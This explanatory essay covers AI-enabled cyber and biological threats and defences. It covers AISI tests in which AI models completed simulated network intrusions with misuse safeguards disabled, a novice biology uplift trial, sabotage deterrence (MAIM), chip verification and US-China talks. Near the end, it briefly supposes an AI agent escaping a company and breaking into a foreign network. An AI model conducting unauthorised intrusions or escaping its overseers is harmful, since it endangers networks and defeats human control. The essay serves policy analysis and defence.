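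Developers can also search for flaws before they release software. In the earlier model of software flaws, when each side found 50 of 100 flaws at random, the attacker had 25 that the defender had missed. But if both sides use the same AI model, they will tend to find the same flaws. If 90 percent of their findings overlap, a developer who searches first leaves the attacker only five. Early access to a new AI model therefore helps defenders a good deal, though they have to use the time to install repairs as well as to find flaws.

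For some programs, developers can prove mathematically that the code meets its specification. In 2009 researchers in Australia published such a proof for the core of a small operating system called seL4. It covered about 8,700 lines of code and took years of expert work, whereas a modern operating system has tens of millions of lines. If AI makes such proofs much less work, defenders could remove whole classes of flaws from the most important programs instead of hunting for them one at a time. But a proof doesn't catch mistakes in the specification, and it can't stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password.

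There is already some evidence that AI can help defenders find software flaws. Bengio and colleagues report that Google's Big Sleep agent helped identify a critical flaw in a widely used database program. In a competition run by DARPA, a Pentagon research agency, AI found 77 percent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, and some that were already there. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes as a security testing alliance with rival laboratories and other companies. The best measure of such a project is how many repairs users install, because a long list of unrepaired flaws is useful mainly to anyone who steals it.

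Lennart Maschmeyer, a political scientist who studies cyber conflict, argues in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* that AI is weak at creativity and deception, the hardest parts of attacking, but strong at recognising patterns quickly, which defence depends on. He cites a 2026 intrusion in which an AI agent tried so many things so fast that its victim soon noticed. Defenders can also exploit the weaknesses of AI attackers, for example by planting false information or tasks that waste their computing time. He expects attackers to benefit for a while, because defenders adopt new tools slowly, but he expects large organisations to become harder targets after that.

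### Why they might not

The cost of running AI could favour attackers. Withers points out that the most capable AI models increasingly need a lot of computation each time they are used. If a thorough search for vulnerabilities costs $500 per system, an organisation with 10,000 different systems would pay $5 million to search them all, while an attacker could search only the ten most promising for $5,000. The defenders' disadvantage is smaller when many organisations run the same software, because they can share the cost of one search and one patch.

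New code brings new flaws. If developers add 20 flaws a month and each lasts three months before someone repairs it, there are 60 at any time. Cutting the repair time to a quarter of a month reduces this to five. If AI also lets developers write three times as much code with the same share of mistakes, the number rises to 15, which is still far below 60. Defenders would be worse off than before if the volume of flawed code grew by a larger factor than the repair time shrank.

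Many intruders don't need a software flaw. ITPro reports that 88 percent of incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's annual report began in one of four ways. These include phishing, which means tricking people into giving away access, and the misuse of valid accounts. Better code wouldn't prevent either. Passkeys, which replace a typed password with a secret held on the user's device, help because the device won't release the secret to a fake website. But an attacker can still persuade an employee to approve a payment or reset an account.

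Defenders also have more to lose when AI makes a mistake. An attacker whose tool crashes can try again, but a hospital whose security software shuts down the wrong machines can harm its patients. Bengio and colleagues say that AI tools are hard to adopt in critical sectors because there are no standard ways to check their quality, and that attackers don't have this problem. They leave open whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and think the answer depends partly on research funding, deployment standards and who gets access to models.

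### What AI models did in the British tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI models can break into them. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the Anthropic model was the first to complete a 32-step attack called The Last Ones, which AISI thought would take a human about 20 hours. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

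Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that a month later, a newer version of the same model did better and also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI then built a much harder network called Zero Energy, taking security advice from the NCSC and leaving no deliberate way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had broken in.

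| Test | Model | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **The Last Ones, April** | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| **The Last Ones, May** | Newer Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| **The Last Ones, May** | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| **Industrial system, May** | Newer Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| **Zero Energy, December** | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| **Zero Energy, December** | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
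| **Zero Energy, December** | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The December totals come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and exclude one GPT-6 Astra run that an unrelated fault cut short. The samples are small, and a model with a true success rate of 78 percent would still succeed in all twelve attempts about one time in twenty. But the difference from the older model is too large to be luck.

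The typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The fastest took a little over five hours and cost around $50 (Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*). Human experts had spent five months designing, building and securing the network.

Several features of the test made it easier than a real attack. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems without passwords, when they should have had to break in first. AISI had switched off one of Windows' protections for stored credentials, and the machines lacked the latest patches. Help Net Security also notes that the network was small and didn't use the cloud services most organisations rely on. Most importantly, the test had no security team, so although software on each machine looked for signs of attack, nobody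 responded. An attacker would probably find it hard to go unnoticed for fifteen hours in a network that people were monitoring.

The NCSC's Peter Haigh therefore warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Both can be right, because the models may be capable of more than they showed against this network and still fail against a good security team.

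The test weakens part of Maschmeyer's argument. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which looks a lot like the creativity he thought AI lacked. The test does not affect his argument about detection, which AISI did not test.

AISI also disabled the models' safeguards against misuse, so a member of the public could not simply repeat the attack. That protection may not last. Fakti.bg reports that, according to AISI, models anyone can download may reach a comparable level in 2027. Capabilities are also improving faster than organisations replace equipment. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* found that two later models had beaten that trend. If the length kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would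 grow about 34-fold in the two years an organisation might take to replace an old system.

Actual attacks have so far been much cruder than the simulated ones. The NCSC told TechCrunch that attackers using autonomous tools were finding weak passwords and exposed services, not new flaws (UA.News). Defenders already know how to fix these weaknesses, which fits the idea that attackers have a temporary advantage. That advantage will end only if organisations that have neglected basic security for years now improve it.

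### Making an outbreak fail

Defence against disease differs from interception because it can end an outbreak without stopping every infection. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. If R starts at 3, preventing a little over two-thirds of transmissions is enough to end the outbreak.

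Suppose 100 people catch an engineered virus with an R of 3, meaning that each infected person infects three others on average, and each round of infection takes five days. Without countermeasures, the tenth round, after 50 days, would bring about 5.9 million new infections. If cleaner indoor air prevents 40 percent of transmissions and respirators prevent 40 percent of the rest, R falls to 3 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 1.08, and the tenth round would bring about 216. If isolating patients prevents 20 percent of the remaining transmissions, R falls to 0.86 and the outbreak shrinks, though none of the three measures would be enough alone.

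| Measure | How ready it is | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Early detection** | Routine for some known viruses, patchy for unknown ones | $130 million a year for 500 sites tested weekly at an assumed $5,000 a test |
| **Respirators** | On sale now, but few places have enough in store | About $1 for a disposable one, $20–50 for a reusable one |
| **Cleaner indoor air** | Filters are on sale now, ultraviolet systems are less common | A few hundred dollars for a portable filter, plus upkeep |
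| **Vaccines** | Quick to design for some viruses, unavailable for others | About $20 a dose in 2020 |
| **Treatments** | Good for some infections, mostly experimental as broad protection | About $530 a course for a leading COVID-19 antiviral in 2021 |

Early detection works by looking for unusual genetic material in sewage or patient samples. Finding the outbreak above at 100 infections instead of 10,000 would gain about three weeks. The extra time helps only if governments use it, and a warning about a new disease will often be ambiguous. Tests for known viruses are cheap, but looking for anything unfamiliar means sequencing everything in the sample, which costs more and produces false alarms.

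Respirators are the measure a government could have ready soonest. Reusable ones for 30 million essential workers would cost about $1.2 billion at $40 each. They don't depend on knowing what the pathogen is, and they let workers keep power stations and food deliveries running even if everyone else stays at home. But workers need to have them before an outbreak, because factories can't make enough during one. A respirator that fits badly also protects much less.

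Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light remove or kill germs in a room and, unlike masks, don't depend on people remembering to wear them. Two portable filters for each of two million classrooms would cost roughly $800 million at $200 each. Such equipment would also reduce ordinary colds and flu, so a country would benefit even if no attack came. But fitting out enough buildings takes years, and clean air does little against a disease that spreads through water or insects.

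Vaccines take longer. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and the first volunteer received an experimental vaccine nine weeks later. Testing and approval took until December. The United States paid $1.95 billion for its first 100 million doses of the Pfizer vaccine. The G7 countries have since backed a goal of having vaccines ready within 100 days. Even that would be too slow for an unchecked virus with an R of 3. If the cheap measures held R at 1.08, new infections would grow only about fivefold in 100 days, which would leave time to prepare a vaccine.

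No one can promise a vaccine for every pathogen, and four decades of research have not produced one for HIV. Many antivirals have to be given early and work against only a few viruses. Bengio and colleagues think AI-assisted detection and development of vaccines and drugs will probably be a key part of the response to biological risk. But AI can speed up drug design much more than human trials or factory construction.

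### Can AI turn novices into biological attackers?

The need for these defences depends partly on how many people can make a dangerous pathogen. Bengio and colleagues report that one OpenAI model outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures, though answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete harmless tasks resembling the steps needed to build a virus. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use leading AI models with the safety filters switched off. Nobody received instruction in the laboratory work itself.

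Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant. At growing cells, 68.8 percent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without it. People with AI also generally got further before failing. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62.

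The trial is good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a modest one, because only nine people finished the central tasks and it could easily have missed a doubling. The participants with AI also became less convinced over time that it was helping them. The models often suggested the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

The models in this trial date from mid-2025, and the systems available now are much more capable. Bengio and colleagues call the wider evidence mixed. Some earlier studies found little or no benefit from AI, while a later one found that AI helped substantially with stand-in tasks related to acquiring a biological weapon. Several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models because they couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. We also can't learn much from the trial about trained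 biologists, who already have the manual skills that most of its participants lacked. Bengio and colleagues say experts still disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or makes skilled people more efficient.

They describe substantial uncertainty about how these capabilities affect the real risk, because anyone making a weapon also needs materials, equipment and practice. One cheap defence is to limit access to the materials. Companies that make DNA to order can check what customers ask for, which makes an attack harder and riskier to prepare.

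### How the two fields differ

| | Cyberattack | Engineered disease |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed of repair** | Hours or days to write a patch, weeks or years to install it everywhere | Days to hand out stored respirators, months or more for a vaccine |
| **Attempts** | Many, often cheap and automatic | Few, slow, and dangerous to the attacker |
| **After a failure** | Try another target the same day | Weeks or months of new work |
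| **Worst case** | Long failures of power, hospitals or payments across a country | A pandemic that kills many millions |

A cyber defender will face thousands of attempted attacks. It can tolerate some successful ones because it can restore most systems from backups and learn from each break-in. The exceptions are attacks that hit many essential services at once or reach nuclear command systems.

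A biological defender may face only one attempted attack in a decade, but it must have its defences ready beforehand. The World Health Organization estimates that COVID-19 was probably associated with about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, which no later vaccine could reverse. A slow response matters more for disease than for cyberattacks because infections keep spreading in the meantime.

On present evidence, attackers are gaining faster in cyber than in biology, but a rare successful attack would do more harm in biology. Defenders can also prepare more cheaply for biological attacks before attackers become capable, because respirators and air filters work even against pathogens that nobody has invented yet. A software patch, by contrast, works only against a flaw that somebody has found.

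### How much denial is enough?

Defence can deter criminals if it makes attacks unprofitable. Suppose a successful break-in is worth $100,000 and an attempt costs $168, the typical price of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy. Without fear of arrest, attacking is profitable if more than about one attempt in 600 succeeds. A one in a thousand chance of an arrest that the criminal would pay $1 million to avoid raises the effective cost of each attempt to $1,168, so more than one in 86 must succeed for attacking to be profitable. If victims also keep good backups and refuse to pay ransoms, so that a success is worth only $10,000, the threshold rises to about one in nine.

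Real attacks cost more than $168, because the attacker has to get into the network first and then turn access into money. The comparison still shows why punishment is worth keeping, even where it can't deter attacks on its own. In this example, a small chance of arrest makes the required defence seven times less demanding. Backups don't stop intrusions, but they make the requirement another ten times less demanding.

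A government planning a war, by contrast, may want the power to fail on the day of the invasion. Withers observes that sophisticated cyberattacks have needed months of planning, and that they played a fairly modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. If the plan requires five power companies to fail at once, and each attack has an independent 60 percent chance of working, the plan works only 8 percent of the time. Moderate defences may discourage such an attack. They would be less useful against someone who attacks all five but is content to damage any of them, since at least one attack would succeed 99 percent of the time.

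Withers fears that AI could reduce that difficulty by automating attacks from start to finish. Maschmeyer warns that if defenders learn from every intrusion, an attacker may save its best methods for one enormous attack instead of using them up in small ones. Better defence could then make attacks rarer but more severe.

Limiting harm and deterring an attack differ most in the case of disease. A defence that cuts the expected deaths from an attack from a million to 100,000 saves 900,000 lives, but someone who wants to commit mass murder may still think 100,000 deaths worth the effort. Even if R, the average number of people each case infects, is only 1.08, such a person has some hope of success. In a simple standard model, the chance that a single case starts a large outbreak is 1 − 1/R, or about 7 percent, and with ten separate cases it is 54 percent. If R is below 1, a large outbreak is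 very unlikely however many times the attacker tries. A country that could reliably push R below 1 within days might therefore discourage even people with nothing to lose, at least those who understood the defence.

Governments are easier to discourage, because they already have reason to fear that a contagious weapon will spread back to their own people. Defences can weaken that fear as well as strengthen it. A state that secretly vaccinated its people against a rare disease would seem to be preparing to use it as a weapon, just as a state that shields its cities from missiles may look ready to strike first. States can reduce that suspicion by sharing vaccines and outbreak data openly, and by choosing measures such as cleaner air, which have an obvious peaceful purpose because they also protect against ordinary winter illnesses.

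## Should states slow the spread of weapons, build defences first, or threaten sabotage?

An attack is not worthwhile when its chance of success times the attacker's gain (s × G) is smaller than the expected punishment plus the cost of attacking (r × C + k). Better defences lower s, but they take time to build, and some attackers may get their weapons before those defences are ready. Governments could speed up the defences or delay the attackers. The most drastic proposal is to sabotage any AI project that threatens to make one state dominant.

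### Building the defence first

Nick Bostrom has argued since 2002 for differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, a quick way to make vaccines is far more useful if it arrives five years before anyone can engineer a virus at home than if it arrives five years after.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related idea in 2023 called defensive accelerationism, or d/acc. He wants inventors to quickly develop technologies that protect people from physical attack, disease, hacking and false information. Bostrom's version needs somebody with the authority to slow dangerous work, but Buterin distrusts concentrated power and prefers defences that people can use without putting anyone in charge, such as air filters and secure software.

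Building defences first lowers s for every attacker, including one who can't be identified or has nothing to lose. It fails against someone who attacks before the defences are ready or finds an unprotected target.

Many defensive tools also help attackers. Software that finds flaws in a hospital's network can help someone break into it, and the image recognition that steers an interceptor drone can also steer an attack drone. Suppose an attacker who fears no punishment would gain $10 million from a successful attack, has a 40 percent chance of success and must spend $3 million to try. The expected gain is $4 million, so the attack is worth trying. If a new defensive tool cuts the chance of success to 20 percent, the expected gain falls to $2 million, which is less than the attack costs, and the attacker gives up. But if the attacker can use the same tool to cut the cost to $1 million, the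 attack is worth trying again.

Supporters of d/acc therefore have to choose carefully what to accelerate. Cleaner air, backups and spare transformers are almost useless to an attacker. Flaw-finding software is worth accelerating if defenders get it first and install the repairs. A missile shield is harder to judge, because it protects against an attack by a small group but may make a nuclear rival fear a first strike.

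### How long is the adaptation buffer?

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in the most advanced AI models and its spread to everyone else. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wants defenders to use this time to prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do. Many of the preparations don't involve AI. Her examples, which she offers only as a sketch, include helping power and water companies rework their security, planning for recovery from large cyberattacks and storing protective equipment for an outbreak.

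*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar case. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread, whether by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them or remedying the damage. A DNA company that turns away a suspicious customer raises the attacker's costs (k), and a repaired software flaw lowers the chance of success (s). Remedies lower G for an attacker who wants lasting damage, since a one-day blackout achieves less than a month-long one.

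Defenders have little time to prepare before a new AI capability spreads. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months on average, or perhaps eight if public benchmarks understate the gap, and most defences take longer than that to build.

| Defence | Time needed | Ready within four months? |
|---|---|---|
| **Installing a software patch** | Hours to weeks in a well-run network | Yes, except on old or neglected machines |
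| **Handing out respirators** | Days | Only from an existing stockpile |
| **Vaccine for a new virus** | 11 months for COVID-19, with a goal of 100 days | Only if governments meet the goal |
| **Cleaner air in most public buildings** | Years | No |
| **First stage of Golden Dome** | About three years | No |
| **Raising Patriot interceptor output to 2,000 a year** | Seven years | No |

A buffer of a few months is therefore long enough to install fixes and distribute existing equipment, but too short to build much. Defenders get extra time against weapons that also need a laboratory or a factory, so the buffer is shortest for cyberattacks.

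Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the wide release of dangerous capabilities, and researchers can forecast those capabilities earlier. Suppose a defence takes 24 months to build, the buffer lasts six months, and each month without protection carries a 5 percent chance of a successful attack. A government that starts work when the capability first appears leaves the country exposed for 18 months, with a 60 percent chance of at least one successful attack. Delaying wide release by another six months reduces that chance to 46 percent. Starting a year earlier instead, because of a good forecast, reduces it to 26 percent. With both, the defence is ready by the time the capability is widely released.

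Forecasts can be wrong. Toner cited an OpenAI assessment that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, and concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun. The later trial with mid-2025 models found no clear benefit to novices, so the warning may have been early. Preparing too early is a less serious mistake than preparing too late, because stored respirators will still work in five years.

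The buffer can also disappear without warning if someone discovers a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Toner doubts that adaptation would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts to make societies more resilient to AI "uneven and largely untested".

### Restricting access

*Superintelligence Strategy* is a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It includes a plan to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and criminals. Governments would track advanced chips, developers would protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and safeguards would stop models from sharing dangerous knowledge. These measures would raise k in the inequality.

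Toner's main objection is that the plan can't last. Training the most advanced model costs more every year, but reproducing a given level of ability gets cheaper. If a dangerous capability costs $100 million to reproduce today and the cost falls by two-thirds a year, it will cost about $11 million after two years, $1.2 million after four and $46,000 after seven. A government can watch the few organisations that spend $100 million on computing, but it can't watch everyone who can spend $46,000.

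She compares this with a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to worry about the traces in ordinary soil. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that real nuclear controls have required an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It argues that these controls were at least somewhat enforceable because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium. Once people can download an AI model, there is no equivalent material to control.

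Restrictions also hurt legitimate users. Hospitals and small software companies may need open models to find flaws in their own systems, and independent researchers use them to study risks. Whoever decides which users get the best models gains a lot of power. As the necessary hardware gets smaller, enforcement would require monitoring more and more private computers, which is close to the intrusive policing that made readers uneasy about Bostrom's remedy.

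These objections are much weaker against a delay of a year or two, which Toner supports. She reports that many advocates of non-proliferation say they want only such a delay when she presses them. They tend to expect very fast progress and to worry at least as much about AI escaping human control as about terrorists. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, however, propose preventing access indefinitely.

Controls on materials, such as screening DNA orders and watching for uranium enrichment, will probably stay effective longer than controls on software, because they still hinder an attacker who has an excellent AI model. Neither kind of control does much to stop a group with a willing state supplier, such as the Houthis.

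### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang instead propose that rival states deter one another through the threat of sabotage, an approach they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect that rivals would sabotage any state that tried to build superintelligence alone, using methods that range from cyberattacks on its data centres to missile strikes. If every government expects this, none should try. They argue that AI projects are already vulnerable to such sabotage and that states should keep them that way.

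In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Delaney reduces the argument to three premises. For simplicity, he treats the United States as the leader in AI and China as the saboteur, though the roles could be reversed.

| Premise | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| **China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops ASI** | about 70% |
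| **If so, China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months** | about 60% |
| **If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war** | about 60% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM slows AI development as its supporters expect. The same numbers imply about a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. They are one researcher's guesses, but they show the policy could plausibly lead to a confrontation almost as often as a settlement.

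MAIM threatens to make a project fail, so it is mainly a form of deterrence by denial and, despite its name, works quite differently from mutually assured destruction. It lowers the leading state's chance of achieving dominance (s), and the risk of a wider war adds some fear of punishment.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argue that AI lacks most of the features that made nuclear deterrence work. A government can see missiles coming, but an AI project might be underground or spread over many sites. Even a visible data centre reveals little about how capable its models are. A defence of MAIM posted under their article replies that the most alarming project, using thousands of AI systems to automate AI research completely, would probably take months and be noticeable enough to disrupt. Large data centres are hard to hide, but a rival would still need good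 spies to learn whether the computers inside were doing AI research or answering customers' questions.

It is also unclear what should trigger sabotage. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas a state can approach superintelligence through many small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Delaney answers that vague threats can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, and it is probably more careful as a result. A rival could also start with minor sabotage to show how seriously it takes a project. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, is more doubtful. She thinks particular military uses of AI are easier to deter than its development, because it is hard to make a clear threat about a capability nobody can yet describe. If everyone believes superintelligence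 would bring an enormous advantage, no available threat may be enough to deter its development.

Sabotage could lead to a much larger war. According to Wildeford and Delaney, the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than nuclear retaliation. Delaney thinks gradual escalation would leave time to negotiate, but it would also give the United States time to move its computers underground. If China expects sabotage to become impossible soon, it has a reason to act early and hard, and the same kind of pressure to strike first makes nuclear crises dangerous.

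Whether sabotage works depends heavily on how quickly its victim recovers. Suppose a project needs 24 months of uninterrupted work and a rival manages one successful attack a year. If each attack stops work for two months, the project takes a little under two and a half years. With six-month stoppages it takes about four years, and with twelve-month stoppages it never finishes. Delaney points out that AI computing is still concentrated in a few places, which makes long delays plausible for now. A rival could also plant malicious code in a model, or just claim to have done so, and leave its owner afraid to use it for military purposes.

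MAIM also depends on what happens to nuclear deterrence. Delaney notes that American dominance is less likely if China can still retaliate. China would then have less reason to risk war over data centres. Quieter submarines and better-hidden launchers might therefore reduce the temptation to sabotage AI projects.

None of this does much to stop small attackers, because a group running a downloaded model on eight graphics processors has no large data centre to attack. Sabotage could delay the first appearance of a dangerous capability, and so its eventual spread, but it would also delay the AI tools that defenders want.

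MAIM may even help small attackers. Delaney suggests that people who prefer it to an American race for superintelligence should not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what a project is doing and disrupt it without missiles. But a model that Chinese intelligence can reach is also easier for others to steal, and the non-proliferation part of the same strategy requires developers to secure their model weights. A developer would need security that a great power's spies could get through but nobody else could.

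### What could an agreement verify?

States could instead agree to limit dangerous weapons or AI projects. They could also limit defences that threaten each other's ability to retaliate, as the ABM Treaty did. Inspectors or satellites can count warheads and interceptors, at least in principle, because they are physical objects.

Checking an AI system is much harder than checking a missile. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe inspections under the 1987 treaty that banned a class of missiles. Two Soviet missiles looked the same from outside, but only one was illegal, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable measurement can show what an AI model will do. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that formal limits may be premature, and that states could start with confidence-building measures,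 which reduce risk through openness and cooperation.

Some researchers want to verify computer chips because they are physical objects. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose attaching a small security processor to each powerful AI chip, inside an enclosure that detects tampering. The processor could prove to outsiders how the chip had been used, or stop the chip from breaking agreed rules. If enough chips had these processors, a state could check that a rival was keeping to limits on AI training without seeing all its secrets.

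Both sides would have to trust the processor. Each might suspect the other of hiding a back door in the design, so Aarne and Petrie suggest a jointly designed processor, or two processors from rival blocs that must agree before the chip works. Inspectors would also watch the factories and take apart a small random sample of finished chips. If they examined one in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised chips, but only about a 10 percent chance if there were 100. Training a large model in secret would require many compromised chips, but a single chip might be enough to steal a finished model. The sample would almost certainly miss that chip, so inspectors would need other safeguards.

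The technology isn't ready for a treaty of this kind. Security modules already exist, but Aarne and Petrie expect most commercial designs to be too weak to withstand a determined government. They think engineers could introduce a basic version fairly quickly and improve it over time. Even a good system would leave small amounts of unregistered computing power available to criminals. It would help states trust one another and make large secret projects harder, but it would not stop a small group from using a model it already had.

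### Where governments stand

In November, BIS (2026), the American export-control agency, announced a rule to stop foreign companies from getting round US chip restrictions by renting computing power in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres anywhere in the world that provide significant computing power to companies based in China. It also adds licence requirements for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American-owned buyers.

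The same rule loosens controls on the models themselves. It formally cancels the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including a control on exporting model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). This changes little in practice, because the Trump administration had already said it would not enforce the old rule. American policy now concentrates on who can train and run the largest models, which Toner considers more realistic than keeping a fixed capability away from everyone.

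China opposes the new restrictions, but it is also talking with the United States about AI risks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the White House expected a new dialogue to meet by November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents.

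After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That goes further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese state media report, says more generally that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. Neither account describes any way to check compliance.

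The incident channel may be useful sooner. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and broke into a Chinese network, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that it had not ordered the break-in, though Beijing might not believe it.
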